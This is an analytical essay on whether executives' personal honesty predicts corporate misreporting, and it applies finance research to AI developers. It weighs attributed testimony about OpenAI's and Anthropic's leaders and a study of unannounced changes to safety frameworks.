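In a further test, the researchers compared the chief executive and chief financial officer at each of 75 companies that had committed fraud. Both answered to the same board, so the company couldn't account for a difference between them. The SEC was still more likely to name executives with a record.

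The legal records have a likelihood ratio of about 4.4 (20% divided by 4.5%), which is higher than the ratio for use of the infidelity website. But if we assume that 1% of similar companies commit a fraud that the SEC pursues, a record raises the probability of such a fraud to only about 4%. Four fifths of the chief executives at the fraud companies had no record.

#### Leaders with expensive tastes

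Davidson and colleagues classified a chief executive as "unfrugal" if they owned a car that cost more than $75,000, a boat longer than 25 feet, or a home worth more than twice the typical local price. The SEC was no more likely to name unfrugal chief executives as perpetrators than frugal ones, but it was more likely to name other insiders at their companies. The estimated risk that it would name other insiders was 94% lower under frugal chief executives, although the sample was small and the size of this difference is unlikely to be a reliable guide to other companies. Companies with unfrugal chief executives also made more unintentional errors. The yearly risk of a material error was about 41% lower under frugal ones.

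The risk of fraud fell by about 6% with each year that a frugal chief executive stayed and rose by about 6% with each year that an unfrugal one did. If two companies started with the same risk and these rates continued for ten years, the one with the unfrugal leader would have about 3.3 times the other's risk. Frugal chief executives were more likely to appoint frugal finance chiefs and less likely to appoint ones with legal records. There was some evidence that boards monitored unfrugal leaders less closely over time, and that pay packages gave executives more reason to inflate the share price.

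Owning a boat is weak evidence about any one executive, since 53 of the 109 chief executives at the comparison companies were also unfrugal, against 67 at the fraud companies. More importantly, a leader can weaken institutional honesty without personally lying. Tolerating careless checking can make a company's statements less reliable even if every resulting error is sincere. An investigation limited to whether the chief executive told the truth would miss this.

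The two routes also lead to different predictions. A leader who is inclined to deceive mainly threatens the accuracy of statements they approve, and only while they are in charge. Weak controls also threaten the accuracy of reports the leader has never read, and may remain after the leader leaves. An observer of a company with weak controls would learn more by asking who checks the reports, and whether the company has promoted or punished people for finding mistakes, than by asking the leader's friends whether the leader is honest.

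In a well-known example of a leader's indirect influence, Wells Fargo employees opened millions of fake accounts. According to Schnatterly and colleagues, the chief executive didn't take part, but most people trace the scandal to his strategy of selling each customer more accounts and rewarding staff for doing so. An outsider trying to predict the fake accounts would have found the sales targets more useful than the chief executive's personal honesty. *Executives' unethical behaviour with directions for future research* argues that a company's unethical behaviour is "in the final analysis" that of its executives, which may be right about who should take responsibility but doesn't imply that their personal honesty predicts it.

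### Chief executives who backdated their options

A stock option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants it. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, some companies picked an earlier day when the share price had been low and pretended they had granted the option then. This increased the executive's pay and misled investors about it.

In *Unethical Culture, Suspect CEOs and Corporate Misbehavior*, Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett (2013) used this practice, called backdating, as a sign of a chief executive's character. They classified chief executives as suspect if at least 30% of their option grants or exercises fell on the most favourable day of the month. One was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, which later collapsed in a huge accounting fraud. Six of his ten grants fell on the best day of the month. If a month has 21 trading days and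 the dates were random, the chance of this would be about two in a million.

Between 1992 and 2009, 249 chief executives met the test, about five times as many as chance would produce, so around 50 of them may just have been lucky. Including the lucky ones probably made the suspect group look more honest than real backdaters were.

Biggerstaff and colleagues report that 8.82% of companies with suspect chief executives engaged in fraud, compared with 2.94% of similar companies. If each group had about 250 companies, that would be about 22 frauds against 7. About 91% of the suspect companies had no detected fraud. The suspect companies were also 14.55% more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the accounts to do so.

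Backdating stock options is itself a way of misleading investors, so it resembles misreporting more closely than an affair or a speeding ticket does. This probably makes it a better predictor of misreporting but a less pure measure of personal character. A chief executive would often have needed help from directors or other staff to backdate options, so backdating may also be a sign of a weak board.

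Biggerstaff and colleagues tried to rule out backdating being just a sign of a generally lax company. They looked at 178 companies that seemed to have backdated options only for employees below the top executives, and found no link to other misconduct. This suggests that something about the chief executives who benefited mattered too. But these 178 companies may have had a more innocent reason for backdating, such as attracting employees when they were short of cash.

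#### Outside hires and the before-and-after test

The increases in earnings management (adjusting accounts to make profits look better) and in acquisitions occurred mainly in companies that had hired their suspect chief executive from outside. Biggerstaff and colleagues suggest two reasons. A board knows less about an outsider, so it may hire someone it would have rejected with more information. An outsider may also have more freedom to change how the company works.

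The researchers then compared companies before and after a new chief executive arrived. In a hypothetical example, if the share of quarters with signs of earnings management rose by 5 percentage points after a suspect chief executive arrived, and by 1 point after other companies changed leader, the researchers would attribute the 4-point difference to the suspect leader. The actual comparison found that earnings management and acquisitions increased more after suspect leaders arrived than after other changes of leader. The effect was again concentrated in outside hires.

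This is better evidence that a leader can change a company than a simple comparison between companies, because each company's earlier behaviour provides a baseline. It can't rule out that a board decided to pursue higher reported profits and then hired someone willing to deliver them. In that case, outsiders could still treat the new leader's arrival as a sign that reports were about to become less reliable, but a different leader might have done much the same under that board.

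### Traits, temptations and company culture

These studies concentrate on individual leaders, but other causes of dishonesty may matter as much. In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) combined more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. They found that characteristics of the person ("bad apple"), the moral issue ("bad case") and the organisation ("bad barrel") all contributed to unethical choices, and they called for more studies that examine all three at the same time.

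A study that measures only leaders' character can't isolate its effect on misreporting, because a company that hires unscrupulous people may also set unrealistic targets and punish bad news. Part of the effect the study attributes to the leader may come from those practices. The subject of the report also matters, since a chief executive who would never approve a false profit figure might accept a reassuring sentence about a model's dangers.

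Outsiders can learn little about most organisations from the values they proclaim, because a company can proclaim values it doesn't hold. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015), in *The value of corporate culture*, found a section about corporate values on the websites of 85% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, but the proclaimed values appeared to have no bearing on the companies' performance.

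Employees' opinions were more informative. Guiso and colleagues used surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which cover staff at more than 1,000 US companies, according to Chicago Booth Review (2014). Companies performed better when employees thought that top managers were trustworthy and ethical. Peter Klein (2013) points out in *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture* that the data are from a single point in time, so they can't establish whether integrity improves performance or success improves employees' opinion of their managers. Guiso and colleagues tried to allow for the second possibility, known as a halo effect.

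The outcome measure was also performance rather than honesty, so the study doesn't show that companies with well-regarded managers tell the public the truth. But employees see what managers do when no journalist is present, and an outsider would learn more from an anonymous survey of employees than from a company's page about its values. The survey would be less useful if employees owned shares in the company and knew that regulators would read the results.

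Guiso and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies were less able to sustain integrity, while traditional measures of corporate governance made little difference. Going public may therefore weaken an AI developer's culture, though securities law also gives it more reason to be truthful. The study compared companies across the economy, so it doesn't show which effect would be larger at a particular developer.

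### The misreporting that nobody detects

All these studies rely on misreporting that someone caught. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how much goes undetected by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the largest US audit firms, after the Enron scandal in 2001. Its former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined these companies with unusual suspicion.

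The researchers looked only at frauds that had begun before this extra scrutiny. They assumed that the scrutiny had exposed all such frauds at Andersen's former clients, and that these clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier evidence supported. If, for example, frauds were exposed at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies, normal scrutiny must catch about one fraud in three.

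That is close to their estimate of 33%, with a plausible range of 24% to 45%. Because the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds, the true detection rate may be lower. They also estimated that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Nearly all securities fraud cases settle, so what researchers call fraud is usually an allegation never proved in court.

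The earlier example counted only detected infractions. If outsiders catch one infraction in three regardless of who is in charge, the true rate is about 33% in flagged firm-years and 16% in the others. About 67% of flagged firm-years then have no infraction, rather than 89%. The risk is still twice as high in flagged firm-years, so the likelihood ratio rises only moderately, from 2.1 to about 2.5.

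A more serious problem is that some leaders may be easier to catch. Suppose that 15% of both flagged and unflagged firm-years have an infraction, but outsiders detect 74% of infractions in flagged firm-years and 37% in the rest. The detected rates would be about 11.1% and 5.5%, just as in the example, even though the flagged companies behaved no worse.

This probably doesn't explain the whole result for the infidelity website. The infractions in the study occurred before the hackers released the data, and Griffin and colleagues found no press reports that identified the executives as users. So outsiders had little chance to single out companies for their executives' use of the site. But someone careless enough to use a credit card for a secret affair may also be careless about hiding accounting fraud.

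Bias in detection is a greater concern with legal records. SEC investigators may more readily believe that an executive took part in a fraud if they learn that he or she has broken the law before. Comparing two executives at the same company doesn't solve this, since the SEC could be more likely to name the one with a record. Davidson and colleagues accounted for press coverage of each executive, but couldn't observe what investigators thought of them.

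Undetected fraud can also hide a link between character and misreporting. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, studied reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, the media and industry regulators played important parts in detection, and that investors, auditors and the SEC mattered less than people might expect. A leader who frightens employees into silence may therefore have a cleaner record than an equally dishonest leader whose staff speak up. Studies of detected fraud would then underestimate the danger of leaders who silence their staff.

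### Leaders and companies choose each other

Even detecting every case of misreporting wouldn't prove that leaders cause it, because companies don't choose leaders at random. An ambitious board may prefer a chief executive who takes risks, and someone who dislikes close supervision may avoid companies with strict auditors. Economists call this sorting, and it can produce a link between a leader's traits and a company's conduct even if replacing the leader would change nothing.

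Each study deals with part of the problem. Griffin and colleagues got similar results when they matched users' companies with others in the same industry and year, but said they couldn't fully rule out the selection of unethical executives. Davidson and colleagues' comparison within companies handles sorting well for the leader's own participation in fraud, but less well for the leader's effect on everyone else through company culture.

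For that route, they used the share of a company's assets held in cash. They reasoned that companies with plenty of cash would prefer frugal leaders, but that cash wouldn't otherwise affect whether other insiders committed fraud. Their results held up under this method, but the second assumption is questionable. A company with little cash may have to impress lenders, which gives its managers a reason to misreport regardless of the chief executive's tastes.

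Even if a link comes only from sorting, a leader's record can still be evidence about the board that hired them. That may not hold at a different type of company. If a founder chose the board, for instance, the founder's character isn't evidence of whom an independent board was willing to hire.

### From listed companies to a dozen AI developers

Founders run several frontier developers, and how the outside-hire results apply to them depends on why suspect outsiders did more damage. If the reason was that boards knew too little about the outsiders, we can infer little about founders from the results, since nobody hired them. If it was that outsiders had more freedom to reshape the company, founders' character may matter even more, because founders often choose the first employees, the directors and the company's way of working. Founders also tend to stay for a long time, which would give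 the changes that Davidson and colleagues observed more years to build up. The before-and-after test can't measure a founder's effect, because there was no company before the founder arrived.

Statements about AI risk also differ from financial statements. An outside auditor checks a public company's accounts against detailed rules, and the company has to correct material mistakes. There are no equally settled rules for statements about AI risk, so outsiders probably detect less than a third of the misleading ones. Executives would also find it easier to mislead without saying anything false.

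Some financial cases do involve misleading omissions, however. Dyck and colleagues (2023) describe how shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for failing to disclose that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with a rival. In their original set of securities fraud cases, 35% involved a failure to disclose some other legal violation. A developer that leaves a bad test result out of a system card is acting more like these companies than like one that invents a profit figure.

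Schnatterly and colleagues organise their review around three conditions that auditors often use to explain fraud: pressure to commit it, an opportunity, and a way to rationalise it as acceptable. Rationalising may be easier for someone with a dishonest character, but the leader of an AI developer may not need such a character to do it. Someone who sincerely believes that the world will be safer if their company stays ahead could justify a misleading statement as protecting the public. A clean driving record or a faithful marriage would not show how they would act on that belief.

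The small number of developers makes it hard to test any of this directly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between infraction rates of 5.5% and 11.1%, a researcher would need about 380 firm-years under each type of leader. A dozen developers would take more than 60 years to produce that much data, even if they were split evenly between the two types and every year counted as independent evidence. Observers therefore have to borrow likelihood ratios from other industries and should probably reduce them, because a trait that seldom predicts false accounts may predict misleading safety claims even less well.

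## Testimony about the character of AI company leaders

Colleagues, directors and rivals have described the honesty of AI developers' leaders, sometimes under oath. This evidence is about the leaders outsiders want to judge, so they don't have to rely on data from banks or listed companies. Most of it concerns Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The people he allegedly deceived were mostly directors and colleagues, so even a true allegation may imply little about what OpenAI tells the public.

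### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist and a director, had written the board a memo that year accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Sutskever confirmed this in court in May 2026. Helen Toner, another director, testified that no single incident had led to the dismissal and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to the board's oversight.

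Altman disputes this. He told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and said "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to KEYT, a Californian broadcaster. Quartz (2026) reported that he called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given little reason for it beyond his supposed lack of candour.

If the board was right, it had lost some of its ability to check whether the company's public statements were accurate, since it couldn't rely on Altman's answers. But a chief executive might mislead directors to stop them interfering and still approve accurate system cards. The board's announcement didn't accuse Altman of deceiving the public. It also gave no examples of him misleading directors, so outsiders couldn't judge the accusation for themselves.

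Altman returned five days later, after about 700 employees demanded his reinstatement and Microsoft, a major investor, intervened. Employees could have demanded this even if they thought him dishonest. Sutskever also signed a letter supporting Altman's return, and he testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Other employees also stood to lose their jobs or the value of their shares.

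The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the dismissal. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, examined 30,000 documents and found "a breakdown in trust" between the previous board and Altman. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. The dismissal, also according to the summary, hadn't arisen from concerns about product safety, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. The new board unanimously backed Altman.

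That last finding reassures outsiders somewhat, because it suggests the directors weren't reacting to false statements by the company. But the review was about why the board acted, and a company can make misleading statements that its directors never notice. "A breakdown in trust" also leaves open whether the directors were right to stop trusting Altman. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders had to rely on the company when judging whether the firm had weighed the evidence fairly.

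### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* reports that they conducted more than 100 interviews and obtained about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents that Sutskever had compiled for the board. According to Tech Brew, one of Sutskever's memos opens with a list of Altman's alleged habits, and the first item is "Lying". Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, had written in private notes that "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Farrow and Marantz called the documents "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

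Altman spoke on the record several times to the reporters who profiled him for The New Yorker. Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman* describes the profile as carefully adjudicated and criticizes Altman for seeming unable to remember much about the events in question. Altman denies that Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, fired him.

Sutskever and Amodei wrote these documents while they still worked at OpenAI, before they founded competitors. Commercial rivalry between companies can't explain what they wrote, although rivalry inside OpenAI might. Someone compiling a case for a dismissal is also likely to collect the worst incidents and leave out times when the chief executive was frank.

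The number of critics is hard to interpret too. Suppose 5% of colleagues would call any forceful executive a liar. Even a fairly honest one who had worked closely with 400 people would then have 20 such critics, and reporters who spent more than a year looking could find most of them. To learn much from the number, readers would need a similar investigation of other chief executives. They would also need to know what each anonymous critic stood to gain, which only the reporters can judge.

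A summary of *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), an interview with the reporters, mentions potential concerns of fraud and how Altman promotes OpenAI's products to investors, the public, regulators and world leaders. Those allegations matter more to an outsider than the ones about office politics. A chief executive pitching to a government speaks for the company, so a false pitch would be a failure of institutional as well as personal honesty.

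The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, asks in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* whether readers would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. He wants outside review of such decisions. This is a good recommendation even if the allegations against Altman are exaggerated, because outside review would also catch an honest leader's mistakes.

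Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT's Head Honcho* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of how much Altman matters, arguing that the industry will demand scale and speed at the public's expense whoever is in charge. If so, replacing Altman would do little to make OpenAI more honest. But in 2023, the directors, the staff and Microsoft all acted as if it mattered a great deal who ran the company. They may have been thinking more about its products and share value than its honesty, but a person who can affect its products and share value can probably affect its honesty too.

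### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and was its largest early donor. In 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. OpenAI replied that Musk had failed to get control of it and wanted to harm a competitor of his own company, xAI. The legal claims were about promises to Musk, but his lawyers spent much of the spring 2026 trial on Altman's honesty.

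The most specific allegation came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in a video deposition shown in court in May. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman allegedly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, Murati said no. She also said that he had undermined her and that by autumn 2023 he was "not always" candid with her. Altman testified that he disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest, and that he hadn't been aware of some of the specific accusations.

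A lie like this could reach the public through people who believe it. Suppose a developer has announced that its safety board reviews every model before release. If the chief executive falsely tells a colleague that lawyers have approved an exception, the company can release the model without a review while its spokespeople sincerely repeat the announcement. This resembles Hyska's example of an executive who deceives the public by keeping a spokesperson ignorant. But Murati's testimony doesn't establish that OpenAI made a false public statement about the model. Her job also allowed her to question the claim, and a company can stop such a falsehood from spreading if its officers check with the lawyers.

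Murati's account is more credible because she gave it under oath, even though she now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Perjury is a crime, so a witness risks more by lying under oath than by exaggerating to a reporter. But a sworn witness can still be honestly mistaken. Murati could know what Altman said to her and find out what the lawyers had decided, but she had to infer whether Altman knew that he was wrong.

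#### What Altman said about himself

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said he believed so, then changed his answer to yes. Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he typically did but had told the occasional lie, according to Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman answered "I do not think so", as Hairsine (2026) reports in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*.

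An observer can learn almost nothing from these answers. Most honest people have told an occasional lie and would admit it, and a dishonest witness whose lawyers had prepared him well would say much the same, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Altman's statements about his financial interests are more informative, because he made them to people outside the company. In 2023 he told a US Senate hearing that he had no equity in OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he confirmed at the trial that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, and that he has repeatedly denied having a direct stake. His answer to the Senate was true if "equity" means shares in his own name, but it misled senators if they took him to mean that he would gain nothing from OpenAI's success. How serious this was depends on the size of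 the interest. Of all the episodes raised at the trial, it is the most similar to what outsiders want to predict, which is whether AI companies give legislators complete information.

Molo also asked about Helion, a fusion company that hopes to supply OpenAI with electricity. Altman owns about a third of it, a stake valued at roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025. GeekWire reports that he said he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with the company. If he disclosed the stake to the board and stayed out of the negotiations, the conflict of interest is not evidence of dishonesty, though it gives outsiders a reason to ask for proof that he did both.

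#### Seven witnesses or one?

Molo told Altman that seven former OpenAI officials had said he wasn't trustworthy, and that a former director had described a "toxic culture of lying". Seven such opinions are stronger evidence if the witnesses formed them independently.

Suppose an observer starts out 80% confident that an executive is honest, and each critical account is three times as likely if the executive is dishonest. Seven independent accounts would shift the odds by a factor of 3⁷, or 2,187, and reduce the observer's confidence to about 0.2%. If all seven people had based their opinions on the same memo, their accounts would count as one, and confidence would fall only to 57%.

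The accounts of Altman are only partly independent of one another. Toner testified that the board's deliberations started partly from concerns Sutskever had confided to her, and Farrow and Marantz drew on documents Sutskever compiled. But Murati described a conversation she had taken part in. The seven witnesses should therefore count as more than one independent source, but far fewer than seven.

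#### A verdict that left the question open

After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and rejected Musk's claims. They found that he had sued too late, so they did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it. Had they found the suit timely, the jurors would have considered whether OpenAI's founders broke promises to Musk and misused his donations, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

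The jurors who found for OpenAI didn't have to decide whether they believed Altman, so their verdict didn't clear him. They didn't reject the testimony of Murati, Toner or Sutskever either.

### The dispute over Anthropic's leaders

Former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic, and people have cited their reputation for acting on conscience as a reason to trust the company. In an online debate in late 2025, one commenter argued that Anthropic's leaders were unlikely to be conspiring to deceive their staff, because the company is full of people who had quit OpenAI in protest at such behaviour. The journalist Karen Hao writes that the founders built a mythology about being better stewards of AI, and that Amodei repeatedly used the phrase "unlike Sam" in company updates. In her view, Anthropic turned out to differ from OpenAI in style but not substance.

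The commenter's argument is more persuasive about the staff than about the leaders. People who have quit one company over their principles might well quit another and say why, which makes a secret harder to keep. The founders' departure is weaker evidence of principle, since they left to start a company that has made them extremely rich. They couldn't have known it would, but they could have left out of ambition rather than conscience.

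Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI risk, started a debate with a long argument that Anthropic is untrustworthy. He says its leaders gave early investors (including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz) and others the impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself said advanced the frontier. Some employees replied that staying behind the frontier had been a rough strategy at the time and never an explicit commitment.

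Another writer, whom Samin quotes, lists possible explanations for what Moskovitz and others heard from Amodei. They may have read too much into his words, or he may have expressed himself badly. He may have made a commitment and later changed his mind. He may have been vague on purpose, to reassure an important person without promising anything, or he may have lied to his listeners or to himself. The writer argues that outsiders only need to decide how to interpret what Amodei says, not how good a person he is. This is a sensible way to use such evidence. Under most of these explanations, an investor or regulator should ask Anthropic to put a reassurance in writing, whether or not Amodei is honest.

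Samin also compares what Anthropic's leaders have said about regulation with what the company lobbied for. In July 2023 Amodei told the US Senate that the law should require tests and audits while developers train their models. Anthropic later asked California to amend SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill that the governor vetoed, so that the state couldn't enforce it before harm occurred. Samin says the company weakened the bill, tried to kill it, and behaved better than its competitors only because its staff objected. An Anthropic employee called the first claim complicated and the other two false. The employee said the company had wanted to replace a strong bill that couldn't pass with a weaker one that could.

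If Samin is right about the bill, Anthropic gave the public a misleading idea of what it wanted from lawmakers. That would be a reason to doubt its policy statements, but a weaker reason to doubt its test results, which different people write and outside evaluators sometimes check.

One of Samin's allegations is easier for outsiders to examine, because it concerns a public statement about a public bill. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that fines under New York's proposed RAISE Act posed "a real risk to smaller companies". Samin calls this a lie, because the bill would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Clark's sentence does seem misleading, but to show that he lied, Samin would also need evidence of what Clark believed. Clark might have meant companies that are small only compared with Google.

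Samin adds that Anthropic quietly weakened its safety framework and that a co-founder misdescribed its exit contracts. He wants employees to press for stronger governance or consider leaving. Later in the debate he said he hoped to make people trust Amodei and Clark somewhat less, and to encourage governance that would work without trustworthy leaders. Marcus distrusts different people but also asks for better procedures.

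#### Replies from staff and other readers

The same Anthropic employee objected that several of the allegations came from people who had lied about the company before, and that private information supported very different conclusions. Outsiders can't assess that information. The employee also mentioned keeping a written list of developments that would be grounds for resigning in protest. Another reader asked whether the employee's staying meant that the leaders had never lied about anything important. It could mean that only if the list includes lying, and outsiders don't know what is on it.

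A critic of Samin complained that calling Anthropic "untrustworthy" is too vague unless Samin says whether he is comparing it with other AI developers, companies in general or some ideal. The critic disclosed that about two thirds of their wealth was in OpenAI shares, which might have given them a motive to support the attack on Anthropic rather than question it. An OpenAI employee defended both companies and said it made sense for leaders to change their views in a field where people keep learning. Because the employee was also defending their own employer, their defense of Anthropic deserves less weight than a competitor's praise normally would.

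Others thought it a mistake to speak of trusting a company, since it consists of executives, staff, directors and investors who influence different decisions. The reply was that a company still makes promises and either keeps them or doesn't. Outsiders could get the most from this debate by checking those promises, because they can compare a published commitment with what the company did next, whereas Moskovitz's memory of a conversation is hard to verify. Samin removed a quotation about Anthropic's strategy after a reader pointed out that it was someone else's recollection of what an employee had said.

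### Why some leaders attract more testimony

The amount of testimony about a leader depends heavily on events that have little to do with honesty. OpenAI's board split in public, and a wealthy co-founder later sued, so his lawyers could question Altman's colleagues under oath. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and still runs it, hasn't been fired by a board or sued by a co-founder. His colleagues have had no similar occasion to testify about him, so the lack of testimony isn't evidence that he is more honest than Altman.

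The best-known testimony about Meta's leaders concerns China rather than AI safety. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company's executives had lied to Congress, shareholders and the public about their dealings with the Chinese government. Meta replied that her testimony was divorced from reality and full of false claims. She had published a critical memoir a month earlier, so she stood to benefit from the attention. But unlike most of the allegations about Altman, hers directly concerned what a company told outsiders.

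Altman also testified at the trial that Musk, who controls xAI, had at first wanted 90% of the equity in a for-profit OpenAI, and Sutskever testified that Musk's push for control "felt aggressive". These remarks are about power rather than truthfulness, and they come from people Musk was suing or had fallen out with. Musk's own testimony that he gave OpenAI roughly $38 million may be more relevant to whether he keeps his word. That is less than 4% of the $1 billion he initially pledged, although he says he lost confidence in its leaders.

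Law360's *Musk Wants 9th Circ. To Weigh Twitter Investor Trial Loss* reports that Musk lost a separate case in which Twitter shareholders accused him of defrauding them, and that he has asked an appeals court to review the outcome. Unless he wins the appeal, this is stronger evidence than a former colleague's opinion, because it concerns what he told investors and a court has tested it. But the case involved a different company, and his own money was at stake. If traits are local, as Doris argues, the case is a better guide to what Musk tells xAI's investors than to xAI's safety reports.

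### Using the testimony to predict

Many of these judgements came after the conduct they describe. Witnesses who explain in 2026 why they stopped trusting Altman in 2023 know what has happened since, including their own departures. Older documents such as Sutskever's memo and Amodei's notes are more valuable for this purpose because they predate most of what OpenAI has promised and published about safety. An observer can treat them as forecasts and check their accuracy.

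The memos about Altman are not very precise forecasts. Sutskever thought Altman was unsuited to the responsibility of building artificial general intelligence, but that doesn't imply any particular rate of false statements in system cards. Even if the memos are entirely accurate about Altman, they don't help tell the companies apart unless OpenAI has broken promises more often than developers whose leaders prompted no such memos.

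Suppose, however, that an observer accepts every allegation and becomes certain that a chief executive is dishonest. In the earlier invented example, dishonest people run 30% of honest developers and 40% of dishonest ones, so the observer's confidence that the company is honest would fall only from 80% to 75%. If leaders shape their companies much more, so that dishonest people run 20% of honest developers and 60% of dishonest ones, it would fall to 57%. The trial produced much evidence about Altman but hardly any about which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

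Altman has since made public statements that outsiders can check against OpenAI's behaviour. In a September interview, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. Someone who believes Murati would discount this statement more than someone who believes Altman, but both could agree in advance on what would count against it, such as OpenAI releasing a model before finishing the safety tests it had promised.

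## The public record of what AI developers promised and disclosed

An outsider can compare a published promise with the text that replaced it, or with what the company did next, without relying on witnesses. Researchers have done this for most of the main AI developers, and readers can use their results to compare companies' records with what people say about their leaders.

### How often developers announce a changed promise

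When developers revise their safety frameworks, most publish an account of what changed, such as a changelog, an announcement or a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts. In a September 2026 study, Zhu measured how much a reader would learn from these accounts alone.

Twelve developers have a framework. Zhu collected every public version of each and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had revised theirs. The comparison covered 710 commitments, ranging from what a developer says it must do to what it says it may do. A change counts as material if it affects what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firm the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording a promise without changing its strength doesn't count.

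Three changes illustrate how Zhu classified the accounts. Meta used to say that it wouldn't release a model it rated as high risk, and now says it can deploy one with sufficient safeguards. This change is in Meta's changelog, so it counts as announced. Microsoft used to discuss improving its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog lists an adjustment to the schedule but not the direction, so the change is only partially announced. OpenAI promised in 2023 to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the 2025 version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog covers this, so the change is silent.

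The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's own account does not identify. The strict version treats partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient version doesn't. If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number partially announced and *S* the number silent, then

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes. Developers announced 140 of them, did not mention 118, and partially announced 134, telling readers only that something in that area was different. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 64% on the strict measure, which counts partial announcements as unannounced, and 30% on the lenient measure, which does not.

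xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so it has no rate. In one, it removed a numerical limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a test called MASK and added a general statement about acceptable risk in its place. Developers also replaced nine files without changing the version number. Most of these edits were trivial, but in 2025 Meta deleted words that had extended its framework to models that merely match the most capable ones.

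Longer accounts weren't much more informative, but accounts with more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unidentified. The correlation with the strict rate was −0.58 for number of items and −0.24 for length in words, although eight revisions are too few to measure this well.

Excluding 173 new commitments, 75% of the material changes developers made weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share is 70% without the changes that also strengthened the commitment in another respect. A company that weakens a promise and says so has been honest about it, whatever one thinks of the new policy. But on the strict reading, developers failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

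### Anthropic's 2026 revision

The largest revision in the study was Anthropic's move from version 2.2 of its framework to version 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were additions. Anthropic announced 28 of the changes, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. On the strict reading, which counts partially announced changes as silent, 58 were silent.

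Anthropic announced the most important change and explained it at length. Under version 2.2, it would have paused training if a model was becoming capable enough to need stronger security than the company had in place. Under version 3.0, it promises to delay a highly capable model only while it has a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic said in the announcement that it wanted promises it could realistically keep on its own.

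The announcement was less clear about how often the company would test its models. The old framework required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in efficiency), or after six months' worth of improvements from further training and similar methods. In the announcement, the company described a new schedule of risk reports every three to six months, but didn't say that the fourfold trigger was gone.

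Two of the unannounced changes were smaller. Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also weakened its plans for security audits and moved them to a separate compliance document, and the announcement didn't mention the move.

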